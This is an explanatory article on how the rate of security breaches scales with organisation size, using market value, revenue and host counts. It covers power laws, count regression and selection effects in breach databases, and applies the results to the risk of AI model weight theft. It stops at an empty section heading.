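# How Breach Frequency Scales with Organisation Size and Number of Machines, and What That Says About Theft of AI Model Weights

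## What does it mean for breaches to scale with size?

Large organisations suffer more security breaches than small ones because they employ more people who can make mistakes, run more machines that can have flaws, and hold more that is worth stealing. Researchers have tried to measure the difference using public breach databases, insurers' records, government surveys and counts of infected machines, and most of their figures suggest that breaches rise more slowly than size. This matters for AI because a company that serves a large model to the public keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, on many machines, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Breach records from ordinary organisations offer one way to estimate how the risk of theft might grow with the number of machines.

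If an organisation grows a hundredfold, does it suffer a hundred times as many breaches, ten times as many, or the same number? Each answer corresponds to a different value of the size exponent. Finding that value first requires some definitions, because people who count breaches do not all count the same thing.

### Incidents, breaches and sizes

An incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organisation's information or systems. A breach is an incident in which information is exposed to, or taken by, someone not entitled to it. An attack that floods a website with traffic until it goes down is an incident but usually not a breach, since the attackers rarely take any data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly compilation of cases from almost a hundred contributors, makes nearly the same distinction, but it counts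 an incident as a breach only when disclosure is confirmed.

Counting incidents instead of breaches can reverse a ranking. Verizon counted more incidents in finance and insurance than in healthcare (3,809 to 1,492), but fewer breaches (1,300 to 1,438). Other definitions of an incident are broader still. The glossary definition of *cybersecurity incident* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes violations of security policy and events that only threaten to compromise information.

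The breach rate is the expected number of breaches per organisation per year. The annual breach probability is the chance that an organisation has at least one breach in a year. The two are nearly equal for a small firm, but only the rate can exceed 1, and some organisations are breached repeatedly. The bank HSBC, for example, appears 17 times in the data on listed companies from 2006 to 2015 assembled for *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015). Both quantities also need a denominator, which is the set of organisations, breached or not, included in the calculation. The choice of denominator can change the result greatly.

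Size can also be measured by employees, revenue, market value, hosts (the machines on a network) or sites, and these measures are not interchangeable. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that phishing and extortion were more common at companies with many employees and low revenue, while privacy-related events were more common at companies with medium or high revenue. An exponent for one measure therefore has to be converted before it can be applied to another. For example, if market value rose as the 1.2 power of the number of employees, an exponent of 0.5 on market value would become 0.6 on employees.

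### The power law

The usual summary of the relation is a power law:

rate = c × size^b

The constant c is the breach rate at size 1, in whatever unit measures size, and b is the size exponent. Doubling the size multiplies the rate by 2^b. A hundredfold increase in size multiplies the rate by 100^b, which is a factor of 100 if b = 1, 10 if b = 0.5, and 1 (no change) if b = 0. When b is between 0 and 1, the relation is sublinear, meaning that breaches increase less than proportionally with size.

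To turn a rate into an annual probability, suppose that breaches strike independently and at a steady pace. Cut the year into n short stretches, each with a chance of rate/n of containing a breach. The chance of getting through all of them unharmed is (1 − rate/n)^n, which approaches exp(−rate) as the stretches shrink. So the chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − exp(−rate)

Take an organisation of size 1 with a breach rate of 0.01 a year, or one breach a century on average. Its annual breach probability is about 1%. At size 100 the figures depend heavily on b:

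| Size exponent b | Breach rate at size 100 | Annual breach probability | Breach rate per unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 63% | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 15% | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |

The last column is the rate divided by size, or c × size^(b − 1), which falls with size whenever b is below 1. At b = 0.6, the large organisation has 16 times as many breaches as the small one, but its rate per unit of size is about a sixth as high. A hundred separate organisations of size 1 would expect one breach a year in total, whereas a single organisation of size 100 would expect one in about six years. The table does not support concluding that an organisation is safer overall because it is safer per employee. The total rate is the relevant measure for an owner who would lose everything in a single breach.

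### Estimating the exponent

With only two size bands, b is the logarithm of the ratio of rates over the logarithm of the ratio of sizes:

b = ln(rate of large ÷ rate of small) ÷ ln(size of large ÷ size of small)

For the second row of the table this gives ln 15.8 ÷ ln 100, or 2.76 ÷ 4.61, which is 0.6 again. b is harder to calculate from real size bands, because the top one usually has no upper limit. Suppose a survey finds that firms with 250 or more employees have ten times the breach rate of firms with about 10. Then b is 0.59 if the typical firm in the top band has 500 employees and 0.43 if it has 2,000, and the survey may well not report the typical size.

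Data on individual organisations allow a better estimate of how breaches scale with size, but the method has to handle organisations with no breaches. In fields where every case has a positive value, researchers often plot the logarithm of the outcome against the logarithm of size and take the slope of the least-squares line. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) does this for the built area and wages of cities. This method fails for breaches because most organisations have none in a given period, and zero has no logarithm. Of the 4,950 listed companies that Wheatley and colleagues examined, 400 had any event. Dropping the other 4,550 would discard most of the evidence that small companies seldom suffer breaches.

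Count regression gets round this. It treats each organisation's count, zeros included, as a random draw whose expected value follows

ln(rate) = ln c + b × ln(size)

and finds the c and b that make the observed counts most likely. The coefficient on log size is then the size exponent.

The coefficient on size is a constant exponent only if the model uses *log* size, and not every study does. In *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions*, Leslie, Harang and colleagues (2019) modelled 41 clients of a security-monitoring company, each with between 15 and about 32,000 hosts. Their outcome was confirmed malware on the client's machines, with or without data loss, so it is closer to an incident than a breach. They used the raw number of hosts and got a coefficient of 0.0000255. The exponent in such a model is the coefficient times the number of hosts, so it rises from about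 0.01 for the median client, with 500 hosts, to about 0.8 for the largest. That difference comes more from their choice of formula than from the data.

### Why the counts need a negative binomial

Count regression also needs an assumption about how widely the counts scatter around their mean. The simplest is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant rate and has a variance equal to its mean. Breach counts scatter more widely than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2015) counted how many American breaches became public each day, using 2,234 breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. The Poisson distribution fitted very badly. If the daily counts had followed it, a mismatch that large would occur about eight times in ten billion. A negative binomial distribution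 fitted well enough that their test detected no difference between it and the data.

Counts follow a negative binomial distribution when each count is Poisson but its rate varies from case to case according to a gamma distribution. If the mean is m, the variance is m × (1 + γm), where γ measures how much the rates differ. When γ = 0, the distribution is Poisson. Edwards and colleagues thought varying rates were the most likely explanation, since different organisations face different attackers. The journal version of *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) also suggests that organisations may release bad news on Fridays or before holidays. It finds that breaches of 500,000 records or more fit a Poisson instead, either because a different process produces them or because they are too rare to tell the two distributions apart.

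Those are daily totals for a whole country, so they cannot show that breaches cluster in particular organisations. The data on listed companies are more direct. Wheatley and colleagues recorded 735 events across 4,950 companies, an average of 0.15 each. If every company had faced that same rate, about 680 would have had at least one event, but only 400 did. Part of this clustering is the effect of size, which a regression on size accounts for. The negative binomial allows for the rest, such as differences in industry or security quality.

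Ignoring overdispersion mainly makes an estimate look more certain than it is. When Leslie and colleagues moved from a Poisson to a negative binomial model, their coefficient on hosts barely changed, but its standard error doubled. The p-value, the chance of an estimate at least that far from zero if hosts made no difference, rose from 0.002 to 0.128. They concluded that the number of hosts is not a significant predictor of intrusions. With 41 organisations and 13 predictors in the model, they could easily have missed a real effect.

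### When the data record only yes or no

Many surveys record only whether a firm had any incidents, not how many. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, uses a variable that equals 1 if a firm reported at least one incident during 2021 and 0 if it reported none, so a firm with one incident is recorded the same way as a firm with forty. In that study, 18.0% of firms reported at least one incident.

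Fit a power law to percentages like these and the exponent comes out too low among large organisations, because the probability runs out of room. Suppose the true exponent is 1 and the rate at size 100 is 1.0 a year. At size 1,000 the rate is 10. The annual probability meanwhile climbs only from 63% to just short of 100%, a factor of 1.6 for a tenfold increase in size, and the two-band formula returns an exponent of 0.2. A strictly proportional relation has come out looking nearly flat. In general the local slope is

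b × rate ÷ (exp(rate) − 1)

which is practically b at a rate of 0.01, 58% of b at a rate of 1, and 22% of b at a rate of 2.5.

The remedy is to convert each annual probability P back into a rate, −ln(1 − P), before estimating how breaches scale with size. The Canadian 18.0% becomes about 0.20 incidents per firm per year. This is a lower bound on the average rate if firms have different underlying rates, because repeated incidents at the same firms raise the average without raising the share of firms affected. For example, with a mean rate of 1 and γ = 1, the annual probability is 50%, not the 63% that the Poisson formula gives. When P is close to 100%, a few survey answers could also change the estimated rate substantially, since 99% corresponds to a rate of 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9.

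Wheatley and colleagues' exponent of 0.6 on market value describes growth in the rate of breaches, because they counted all 735 events, including repeats, although they describe it as growth in the "probability of victimisation".

### Comparing many organisations and watching one grow

Nearly everything above compares different organisations over the same period. The question of what happens when an organisation grows a hundredfold is about one organisation over time, and the exponent for that growth may differ from the exponent across organisations.

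Scaling across cities at one date can differ widely from scaling within a city as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy followed 19 cities and found that within each one, built area grew roughly in proportion to population, though the rate sometimes changed partway. Comparing the same cities at a single date gave an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7. If that exponent described how each city grows, cities would become denser as they grew, which their individual histories contradict. The two results differ because area per inhabitant varies between cities in ways that correlate with size. Algebraically, the exponent across cities equals the average exponent within cities plus terms for how each city's level and exponent vary with its population.

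The same arithmetic applies to breaches. Suppose that an organisation's breaches rise in proportion to its size as long as its security stays the same, but that larger organisations have better security, so that c falls as size^−0.4. A comparison across organisations then yields an exponent of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If an organisation grew a hundredfold and changed nothing else, it would suffer a hundred times as many breaches, rather than the roughly sixteen times as many that this exponent implies.

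An organisation's own history is also an imperfect guide, because exponents measured over time can reflect other changes in those years. Marquis and Barthelemy found that total wages in American cities had an exponent of about 1.13 when they compared cities, but an average of 4 to 5 when they followed individual cities over time. If attackers became more active everywhere during a decade in which a company doubled its staff, the company's breaches would rise steeply for reasons that had little to do with its size.

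Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of exponent can agree. *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,507 Brazilian municipalities. Exponents for single cities differed widely, but their average was close to the exponent across cities once the researchers removed outside influences and kept only places that were growing fast enough. Marquis and Barthelemy are unpersuaded because the agreement appears only after that adjustment, and it seems to hold for economic output but not for the length of water networks.

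They do accept that a comparison across sizes can describe growth where large systems are close to scaled-up copies of small ones. Their example is Kleiber's law, by which metabolic rate rises as the 3/4 power of body mass, because organisms of all sizes face similar constraints in moving energy around the body. A bank with 200,000 staff differs from a firm with 20 in more than size. It is likely to have a security department, closer regulation and some old systems inherited from mergers. An exponent from comparing the two predicts the small firm's future only if the firm acquires all of these as it grows.

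## How fast do breaches rise with the market value of listed companies?

Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of personal data breaches at companies listed in the United States rises with market value to the power of roughly 0.6, for market values between $100 million and $100 billion. Over that range, market value grows a thousandfold and the breach rate about 63-fold.

The breaches, from 2006 to 2015, came from two public collections, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and DataLossDB, a catalogue that volunteers compiled from news reports. The 4,950 companies were listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Nine of the ten largest had at least one breach. Facebook and Bank of America had eight each, and General Electric had two.

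### Dividing one distribution by another

Wheatley and colleagues did not fit a count regression. They compared the sizes of the companies that suffered breaches with the sizes of all listed companies, and divided one distribution by the other. The division is necessary because small companies are so numerous that they can account for most breaches even if each of them is fairly safe. An invented market of 1,110 companies shows how it works:

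| Market value | Companies | Breaches in ten years | Share of companies | Share of breaches | Share of breaches ÷ share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,000 | 50 | 90.1% | 64.1% | 0.71 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 20 | 9.0% | 25.6% | 2.85 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 8 | 0.9% | 10.3% | 11.4 |

The smallest companies have most of the breaches, but their share of breaches is smaller than their share of companies. The ratio in the last column is proportional to the breach rate. Multiplying it by the average number of breaches per company (78 ÷ 1,110, or 0.07) gives the actual rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 breaches per company. The ratio quadruples each time market value rises tenfold, so its slope on logarithmic axes, which is the size exponent, is ln 4 ÷ ln 10, or 0.60.

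Wheatley and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of market value follows a bell curve, to each distribution. The curve for all companies centres on about $650 million. The curve for victims, which counts a company once for every breach, centres on about $18 billion. They divided the victim curve by the curve for all companies, and also did the division with plain histograms. Both results rose in roughly a straight line with a slope of 0.6.

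The fitted curves also imply absolute rates, which the paper does not state. Averaged over a little more than nine years, these rates are about 0.0025 recorded breaches a year (one every 400 years) for a company worth $100 million and about 0.2 a year (one every five years) for a company worth $100 billion.

### How precise is 0.6?

Wheatley and colleagues give standard errors for the centre and width of each curve, but not for the slope. Carrying those four errors through the division gives an average slope of 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.04. That standard error is too small, because the calculation treats HSBC's 17 breaches as independent and assumes that both distributions are lognormal.

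The slope fitted from the same four numbers rises with company value, from 0.40 at $100 million to 0.86 at $100 billion. It rises because the victims' curve is wider than the curve for all companies, and dividing a wide bell curve by a narrower one produces a line that bends upwards. The breach rate therefore triples between $100 million and $1 billion, and rises sixfold between $10 billion and $100 billion. Some of the bend must come from the choice of lognormal curves, since the histograms looked roughly straight to the researchers. Even so, 0.6 is better understood as an average over the whole range than as a constant.

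The dates of the valuations add some error. Wheatley and colleagues valued each victim on the day before its breach and every other company on 1 June 2014, and adjusted only for inflation. If share prices rose faster than consumer prices in the meantime, a company that suffered a breach in 2009 looks smaller than it would have in 2014. If the victims' values would have been 50% higher at 2014 share prices, the fitted slope would rise by only about 0.06. The list of companies also dates from 2014, so a company that joined the stock market in 2013 had about two years to record a breach, while an established one had more than nine. If recent arrivals tend to be small, this makes the slope too steep.

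### Regressions on listed companies

Unlike the division, a regression can hold other differences between companies constant. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied which American listed companies lose personal data to hacking or malware. They excluded lost laptops and accidental disclosures, and found 188 attacks on 144 companies from 2005 to 2014. Counting multiple attacks on a company in the same year as one left 153 company-years with an attack and 47,310 without, so the annual probability of an attack was 0.32%. The median attacked company had assets of $13 billion, compared with a median of $0.7 billion for the rest.

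They then fitted a probit model, which adds up a score for each company from the logarithm of its total assets and other traits, and converts the score into a probability using the bell curve. In four versions of the model, the coefficient on size was 0.214, 0.248, 0.168 and 0.194, all with p-values below 0.001.

These coefficients can be converted to size exponents by multiplying each by a factor that depends on p, the annual probability of an attack. The factor is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with p of its area to the left, divided by p. At p = 0.32% it is about 3.0, so the four coefficients correspond to exponents of roughly 0.65, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.6. The factor shrinks as attacks become more likely. At p = 2% it is about 2.4, which would reduce the first exponent to about 0.5.

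The agreement with 0.6 is encouraging because Kamiya and colleagues used a different measure of size and a narrower class of breach. They also accounted for industry, which Wheatley and colleagues had too little data to separate from size. But the two sets of exponents do not mean quite the same thing, because the probit model includes a separate term for membership of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. In the first version, that term alone more than doubles a typical company's chance of an attack, so the coefficient on assets leaves out part of the effect of size. This is also not an independent replication, since both teams drew on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse for nearly the same years.

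Later work has not updated the exponent. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, extended the American data to September 2017 and examined 1,713 breaches of more than 10,000 records. They repeated the earlier finding about size but did not compare the victims with all the organisations that could have been victims, and they called for further study of annual breach probabilities by size and sector. They found that hacks of more than 10,000 records became about 8% more frequent each year and hacks of more than a million records about 19%, while the number of breaches of all kinds above 50,000 records stayed flat. The earlier estimate of 0.6 pooled hacks with lost hardware and accidental disclosures, and that mixture has since shifted towards outside attackers.

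Baksy, Caratelli and Olson (2025) dispute that risk keeps rising with size. In *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, a post from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, they conclude that mid-size firms are the most vulnerable, because attackers target small firms less and large firms defend themselves well. If "vulnerable" means having the most breaches per firm, no single exponent could describe the pattern, since a power law has no peak. The listed companies show no such peak up to $100 billion. Both results could hold if the peak lies among firms smaller than most listed companies, or if vulnerability means the chance that an attempted attack succeeds.

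### What the breach databases leave out

Both exponents are estimated from breaches that somebody discovered, disclosed and entered in a database. Kamiya and colleagues note that three states (Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota) had no breach notification law at any point in their study period, and that many others did not require the state government to collect and publish the notifications. As a check, they searched news archives for cyberattacks in 2012 and found 14, all of which were already in the database. This is good evidence that the database includes attacks reported in the news, but it does not measure how many attacks go unreported there.

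If a breach at a famous company is more likely to become public, the measured exponent is too high. For example, if the chance of a breach becoming public rises as the 0.1 power of market value, a measured exponent of 0.6 means a true exponent of 0.5. None of these studies measured that chance. Large companies may also detect a larger share of their breaches, which would have the same effect.

Mandatory disclosures to investors filter incidents differently. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 filings in which 36 listed companies reported a "material" cybersecurity incident. Companies worth less than $2 billion made 24 of the filings and larger ones made 29. The paper does not give the number of companies of each size that could have filed. About 70% of listed companies were worth less than $2 billion in 2014, according to a curve fitted by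 Wheatley and colleagues. If that were still true, larger companies would have filed nearly three times as often per company as smaller ones, which corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.3. Share prices have risen since 2014, so the real exponent is probably lower.

This is a rough calculation from very few filings, and some companies may have filed twice about one incident. It also has the opposite bias to news reports, because an incident that is material to a company worth $500 million may be too small for a company worth $500 billion to report. The gap between 0.3 and 0.6 may therefore come more from which incidents are counted than from how often attackers get in.

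The exponent also depends on how studies count breaches at subsidiaries. Kamiya and colleagues assigned attacks on unlisted subsidiaries to the listed parent, and these made up 82 of their 188 attacks. Wheatley and colleagues likewise treat breaches at two divisions of Sony as breaches of one company. This gives the right total for the parent's shareholders. But if a company buys fifty small firms, their later breaches count as its own, even if the networks stay separate and no machines are added. The exponent therefore combines the effect of having a bigger network with the effect of owning more networks.

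Market value is also only an indirect measure of what attackers can reach. Wheatley and colleagues used it as a proxy for both the number of points open to attack and the amount and value of the data behind them, but a company's share price can double without the company adding any machines. Converting the exponent to machines would require knowing how the number of machines rises with market value, which neither paper measures. The Cyentia Institute's breach statistics sort companies by revenue, which would need a separate conversion.

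Wheatley and colleagues studied only breaches of personal data, and Kamiya and colleagues removed incidents in which no personal data was lost, because companies had no legal duty to disclose them. Neither dataset would include a theft of designs or source code that left customer records alone. If theft of such secrets, including model weights, scales differently with company size, these exponents would not show it.

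### Surfaces and sub-units

Wheatley and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for an exponent near 0.6, one of which is geometric. If a company is like a solid body that attackers can reach only from outside, its exposure grows with its surface, not its volume. The surface of a body in d dimensions grows as its volume to the power (d − 1)/d, which is 1/2 for a flat disk and 2/3 for a ball. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to d = 2.5, a fractal shape between the two.

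This "risk surface" is an analogy, and it offers no independent support for the exponent. Every exponent b between 0 and 1 corresponds to some dimension, d = 1/(1 − b), so no sublinear result could have contradicted the idea. An exponent of 0.5 would have given a dimension of 2, and 0.8 would have given 5. To turn the analogy into a theory, someone would have to measure a company's dimension in another way, for example from how its number of internet-facing machines increases as it grows, and then use that dimension to predict the exponent.

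The other explanation is that breaches happen to parts of companies, and the largest part determines the risk because it is the most visible and vulnerable. Wheatley and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that a company's largest part grows with the company's size as a power law with an exponent of 2/3, which is close to 0.6.

That research is weaker support than it sounds, because it simulated companies instead of measuring the divisions of real ones. In *Power Law Scaling for a System of Interacting Units with Complex Internal Structure* (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1997), each simulated company starts with a single division. Every division grows or shrinks by a random percentage. A large enough gain can split off as a new division, and a division that becomes too small to survive can be absorbed by the original one. In the simulation, the average size of a division grew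 as the 0.66 ± 0.05 power of company size, and the number of divisions grew as roughly the one-third power. The model matched real data quite well on the distribution of company sizes and on how much company growth varies, but its predicted division sizes were not checked against real data.

The simulated exponents also do not lead to 0.6 without a further assumption. Suppose a company of size S has S^(1/3) divisions, each of size S^(2/3). If each division suffers breaches in proportion to its size, the total rises as S^(1/3) × S^(2/3), which equals S. If every division has the same breach rate, the total rises only as S^(1/3). To get 0.6, either each division's breach rate must rise as the 0.4 power of its size, or breaches outside the largest division must hardly matter.

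The second possibility fits poorly with the cases. Sony's breaches in 2011 and 2014 hit different divisions, its PlayStation network and its film studio, so at least one of those divisions was not its largest. The 82 attacks on subsidiaries also suggest that attackers get in at many places, though Kamiya and colleagues do not report how large those subsidiaries were. Wheatley and colleagues concede that the link is "pleasant, but simplistic" and that the number of sub-units may also matter. So far, the only evidence for this explanation is that two uncertain exponents are close together. Unlike the risk surface, it can be tested, by recording which unit each breach hit and its size.

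### Larger companies also lose more in each breach

The number of records lost per breach can rise faster with an organisation's size than the number of breaches does. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) compared records lost with size at 269 universities and 105 listed companies, measuring size by the number of employees, plus students for universities. The 99th percentile of losses, which only one breach in a hundred exceeds, rose as size to the power of 1.3 ± 0.1. For an organisation twice as large, this level was about two and a half times as high.

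This exponent does not show that large organisations suffer more breaches per employee than small ones, because every organisation in the comparison had already had a breach. Maillart and Sornette suggest that larger organisations may store more records per employee and attract more determined attackers. The universities probably also contribute to the pattern, because their size includes the students whose records they hold, so the number of records available to steal rises with size almost by definition.

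Wheatley and colleagues later found a gentler rise with market value. Among 298 breaches of more than 1,000 records at American listed companies, the 90th percentile of records lost grew in proportion to market value raised to the power 0.66, up to about $10 billion, and then levelled off. The paper's text gives 0.66 as the slope for the 90th percentile, but a figure caption gives it as the slope for the 30th and lists 0.18 for the 90th, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The caption probably lists the slopes in reverse order, since the text also describes significant rises at the median and higher percentiles, contradicting the caption.

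If the text is correct, the two effects multiply. Among companies worth less than $10 billion, one worth ten times as much as another has about four times as many breaches, and its large breaches expose about 4.6 times as many records. If breaches of every size grew in that proportion, the larger company would lose about 18 times as many records a year. Total losses would then rise faster than company value, even though the number of breaches rises more slowly. Only the frequency exponent is relevant to the theft of model weights, because the number of records lost in each breach has no direct counterpart there.

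## Why does one breach database give both a steep and a nearly flat rise with revenue?

The Cyentia Institute, a security data research firm, has published two sets of figures for how often companies of different revenues suffer incidents. One implies a size exponent of about 0.5, close to the 0.6 that Wheatley and colleagues found for market value, and the other implies a nearly flat 0.1 or so. Both sets use the same incidents and differ only in the denominator, which is every registered American firm for the steep set and only firms that have already had an incident for the flat one. The flat result is mostly a by-product of that selection. The steep result is probably more accurate, though it may be somewhat too steep.

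### How incidents enter the database

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) uses a commercial database from Advisen, which supplies data to insurers. Advisen compiles the database from breach disclosures, company filings, court cases and freedom of information requests. It matches each event to a company, which is how Cyentia knows the victim's revenue. The database also records financial losses where they are known, which the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse does not do, according to *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*.

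The 2022 study covers 77,000 events at 35,000 organisations between 2012 and 2021, about three quarters of them in the United States. Half of the events were intrusions into computer systems, 23% were accidental disclosures, and 11% were physical, such as stolen laptops. The database also includes attacks that only took a website offline, so the figures cover more than breaches.

A single intrusion can appear in the database many times. When criminals attacked the software supplier Blackbaud with ransomware in 2020, the database recorded events for more than 800 organisations.

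Cyentia estimated annual probabilities by sliding a 12-month window through the decade and counting each organisation's events at every position. This gave up to 107 counts per organisation, compared with ten from calendar years. The extra counts add less information than they seem to, because neighbouring windows share most of their months. For example, a firm's only incident in ten years is counted in about a dozen windows.

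Cyentia then tried several probability distributions on the counts and chose the Poisson log-normal. It is like the negative binomial, except that the logarithm of the firms' underlying rates follows a bell curve. Cyentia fitted the distribution separately for each revenue band.

### Two denominators, two exponents

Nobody has a reliable count of all the firms in the world that could suffer an incident, so Cyentia used two substitute denominators. The "lower bound" divides by all American organisations registered with Dun & Bradstreet, a business-information company. The "upper bound" divides by the organisations in the incident database, all of which have had at least one incident. For each bound, the table gives the annual probability P of at least one incident and the corresponding rate, −ln(1 − P).

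| Annual revenue | Probability, all registered firms | Probability, past victims only | Rate, all registered firms | Rate, past victims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.46% | 11.53% | 0.0046 | 0.123 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.18% | 12.95% | 0.022 | 0.139 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6.56% | 17.04% | 0.068 | 0.187 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 14.20% | 21.93% | 0.153 | 0.248 |
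| More than $100 billion | 29.30% | 29.33% | 0.347 | 0.347 |

Cyentia does not publish size exponents, so the ones here are calculated from its percentages. They exclude the top revenue band, which has no upper limit. The other four bands are three tenfold steps apart, a 1,000-fold rise in revenue. Over that range, the breach rate among all registered firms rises 33-fold, so the exponent is log 33 ÷ log 1,000, or 0.51. Among past victims the rate only doubles, so the exponent is 0.10.

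Converting probabilities to rates assumes that all firms in a band are equally at risk, which is false. Cyentia also reports the probabilities of two or more and three or more incidents. Adding these to the probability of one or more gives nearly the whole expected number of incidents without that assumption. The exponents then become 0.52 and 0.11, so the conversion does not explain the gap between them.

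Neither exponent is constant. Among all registered firms, it falls from 0.68 over the first step to 0.49 over the second and 0.35 over the third, so a power law with an exponent of 0.5 understates how fast recorded incidents rise among smaller firms and overstates it among large ones. The curve fitted to Wheatley and colleagues' data on listed companies gets steeper with size instead, which is another reason not to conclude much from the change in steepness in either dataset.

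### Why counting only past victims flattens the slope

Suppose 1,000 small firms average 0.01 incidents a year each, and 1,000 large firms average 0.1. Over ten years, the small firms have about 100 incidents, spread over 95 firms, and the large firms have about 1,000, spread over 632 firms. If we exclude the firms that had no incidents, the remaining small firms averaged 0.105 incidents a year each and the remaining large firms averaged 0.158, so the tenfold difference in risk shrinks to a factor of 1.5.

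This happens because a firm needs at least one incident to get into the calculation, and one incident in ten years is already a rate of 0.1 a year. A small firm with a true rate of one incident a century looks as if it has one a decade, and so does a firm with a true rate of one a millennium. Large firms are inflated much less, since most of them would have had an incident anyway. If the true rate is r, the average rate among firms with at least one incident in ten years is

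r ÷ (1 − exp(−10r))

which approaches 0.1 as r approaches zero.

Applied to the rates for all registered firms, this formula predicts rates for past victims of 0.10, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20 in the four closed bands. The exponent of these predictions is 0.09, compared with 0.10 in Cyentia's table. Selection on past victims is therefore enough to turn the steep slope into the flat one. The predicted rates are somewhat below Cyentia's, as one would expect if some firms in each band are more prone to repeat incidents than others.

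Cyentia's sliding windows have the same floor. One incident falls in about 12 of a firm's 107 windows, or 11%, which is close to Cyentia's estimate of 11.5% for the smallest band. For the 78% of firms in the database that had exactly one incident, the estimate mostly reflects the length of the study.

A longer study should then have a lower floor and a steeper slope, and this seems to have happened. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers 17 years, 2008 to 2024, and uses only past victims. In its appendix, the probability rises from 0.67 times the overall median for firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million to 2.49 times for those with $10 billion to $100 billion. That is an exponent of about 0.2, twice the 2022 figure. Lengthening the period from ten years to 17 would by itself raise the formula's exponent from 0.09 to 0.14, so it accounts for part of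 the increase.

Cyentia uses past victims because, it reasons, some registered firms may hardly use computers or may not have to disclose incidents, and the firms prone to incidents have probably had one by now. It acknowledges that this likely overestimates the risk, but in 2025 it kept only this version because it considers a cautious estimate better for managing risk. For a firm with revenue of $50 million, the cautious estimate is 25 times the other one.

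The premise also holds up poorly for large companies, where it should be most plausible. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) found that just over 60% of the Fortune 1000, the thousand American companies with the highest revenue, had a publicly known incident in about a decade. Counting only past victims would treat most of the other 40% as not at risk. Some of them surely had incidents that never became public, and others were lucky. It is hard to believe that hundreds of the largest companies in America had nothing for attackers to reach.

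A study could validly measure how often past victims are hit again by selecting firms that had an incident before some date and counting only their incidents after that date. The incident that gets a firm into the sample would then not count towards its rate.

### Why counting every registered firm may steepen it

Dividing by all registered firms has the opposite problem. Cyentia calls the resulting rate a lower bound because the method assumes every registered firm is equally subject to the kinds of incidents in the database, which Cyentia does not believe. If the firms that are not exposed are mostly small, counting them makes the small firms' rate too low and the slope too steep.

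If half of the firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million could not suffer a recordable incident, and all the firms in the higher bands could, the rate for exposed firms in the lowest band would double and the exponent would fall from 0.51 to 0.41. For the exponent to fall to 0.10, about 94% of firms in the lowest band would have to be unexposed. That is implausible, because a firm with $10 million in revenue almost certainly has email, a bank account and employee records. The exponent must therefore be much nearer to 0.5 than to 0.1, although Cyentia may be right that the probability for any organisation lies somewhere between its two bounds.

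The Fortune 1000 is a useful check because it is a fixed list that includes companies whether or not they have had an incident, and none of them is a dormant shell. In the 2020 study, the annual probability of an incident was 10.5% for the bottom 250 companies, 16.7% and 25.4% for the two middle groups, and 45.5% for the top 250. Converted to rates, these probabilities mean that the top group has 5.5 times as many incidents per company as the bottom group. Cyentia does not give the typical revenue in each group, but the exponent would be 0.74 if revenue were ten times as high in the top group as in the bottom one, and 0.57 if it were twenty times as high, so the rise is far from flat in either case.

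The 2020 study also divided by all registered American firms, and this produced an even steeper slope than in 2022:

| Annual revenue | Annual probability in the 2020 study |
|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 0.06% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.39% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.31% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 11.65% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 25.51% |
| More than $100 billion | 89.32% |

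In these figures, incidents rise much less than proportionally with revenue, although Cyentia concluded that a tenfold increase in revenue brings "approximately a ten-fold increase" in incidents, which would be an exponent of 1. Between $10 million and $100 billion, the exponent is 0.63 after conversion to rates, and no step between closed bands reaches a factor of ten. Large companies in this study often had several incidents a year, and adding up the chances of one, two and more incidents, up to ten, raises the exponent to roughly 0.7.

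The study's text gives probabilities of 9.6%, 22.6% and just over 75% for the top three revenue bands, which are lower than those in its chart. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, repeated the lower figures, but using them hardly changes the slope. The probability for companies with revenue above $100 billion fell from 89% in the 2020 study to 29% in the 2022 study, although the two cover mostly the same years. A real fall of that size is unlikely. The more likely cause is that Cyentia switched from counting the share of firms hit in each window to fitting a distribution. There are few companies this large, so their estimates are best left out when fitting an exponent.

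Like the estimates for listed companies, all these figures depend on incidents becoming public. According to a footnote in the 2020 study, large firms may not have more breaches, only more that become known.

### The slope has fallen since 2009

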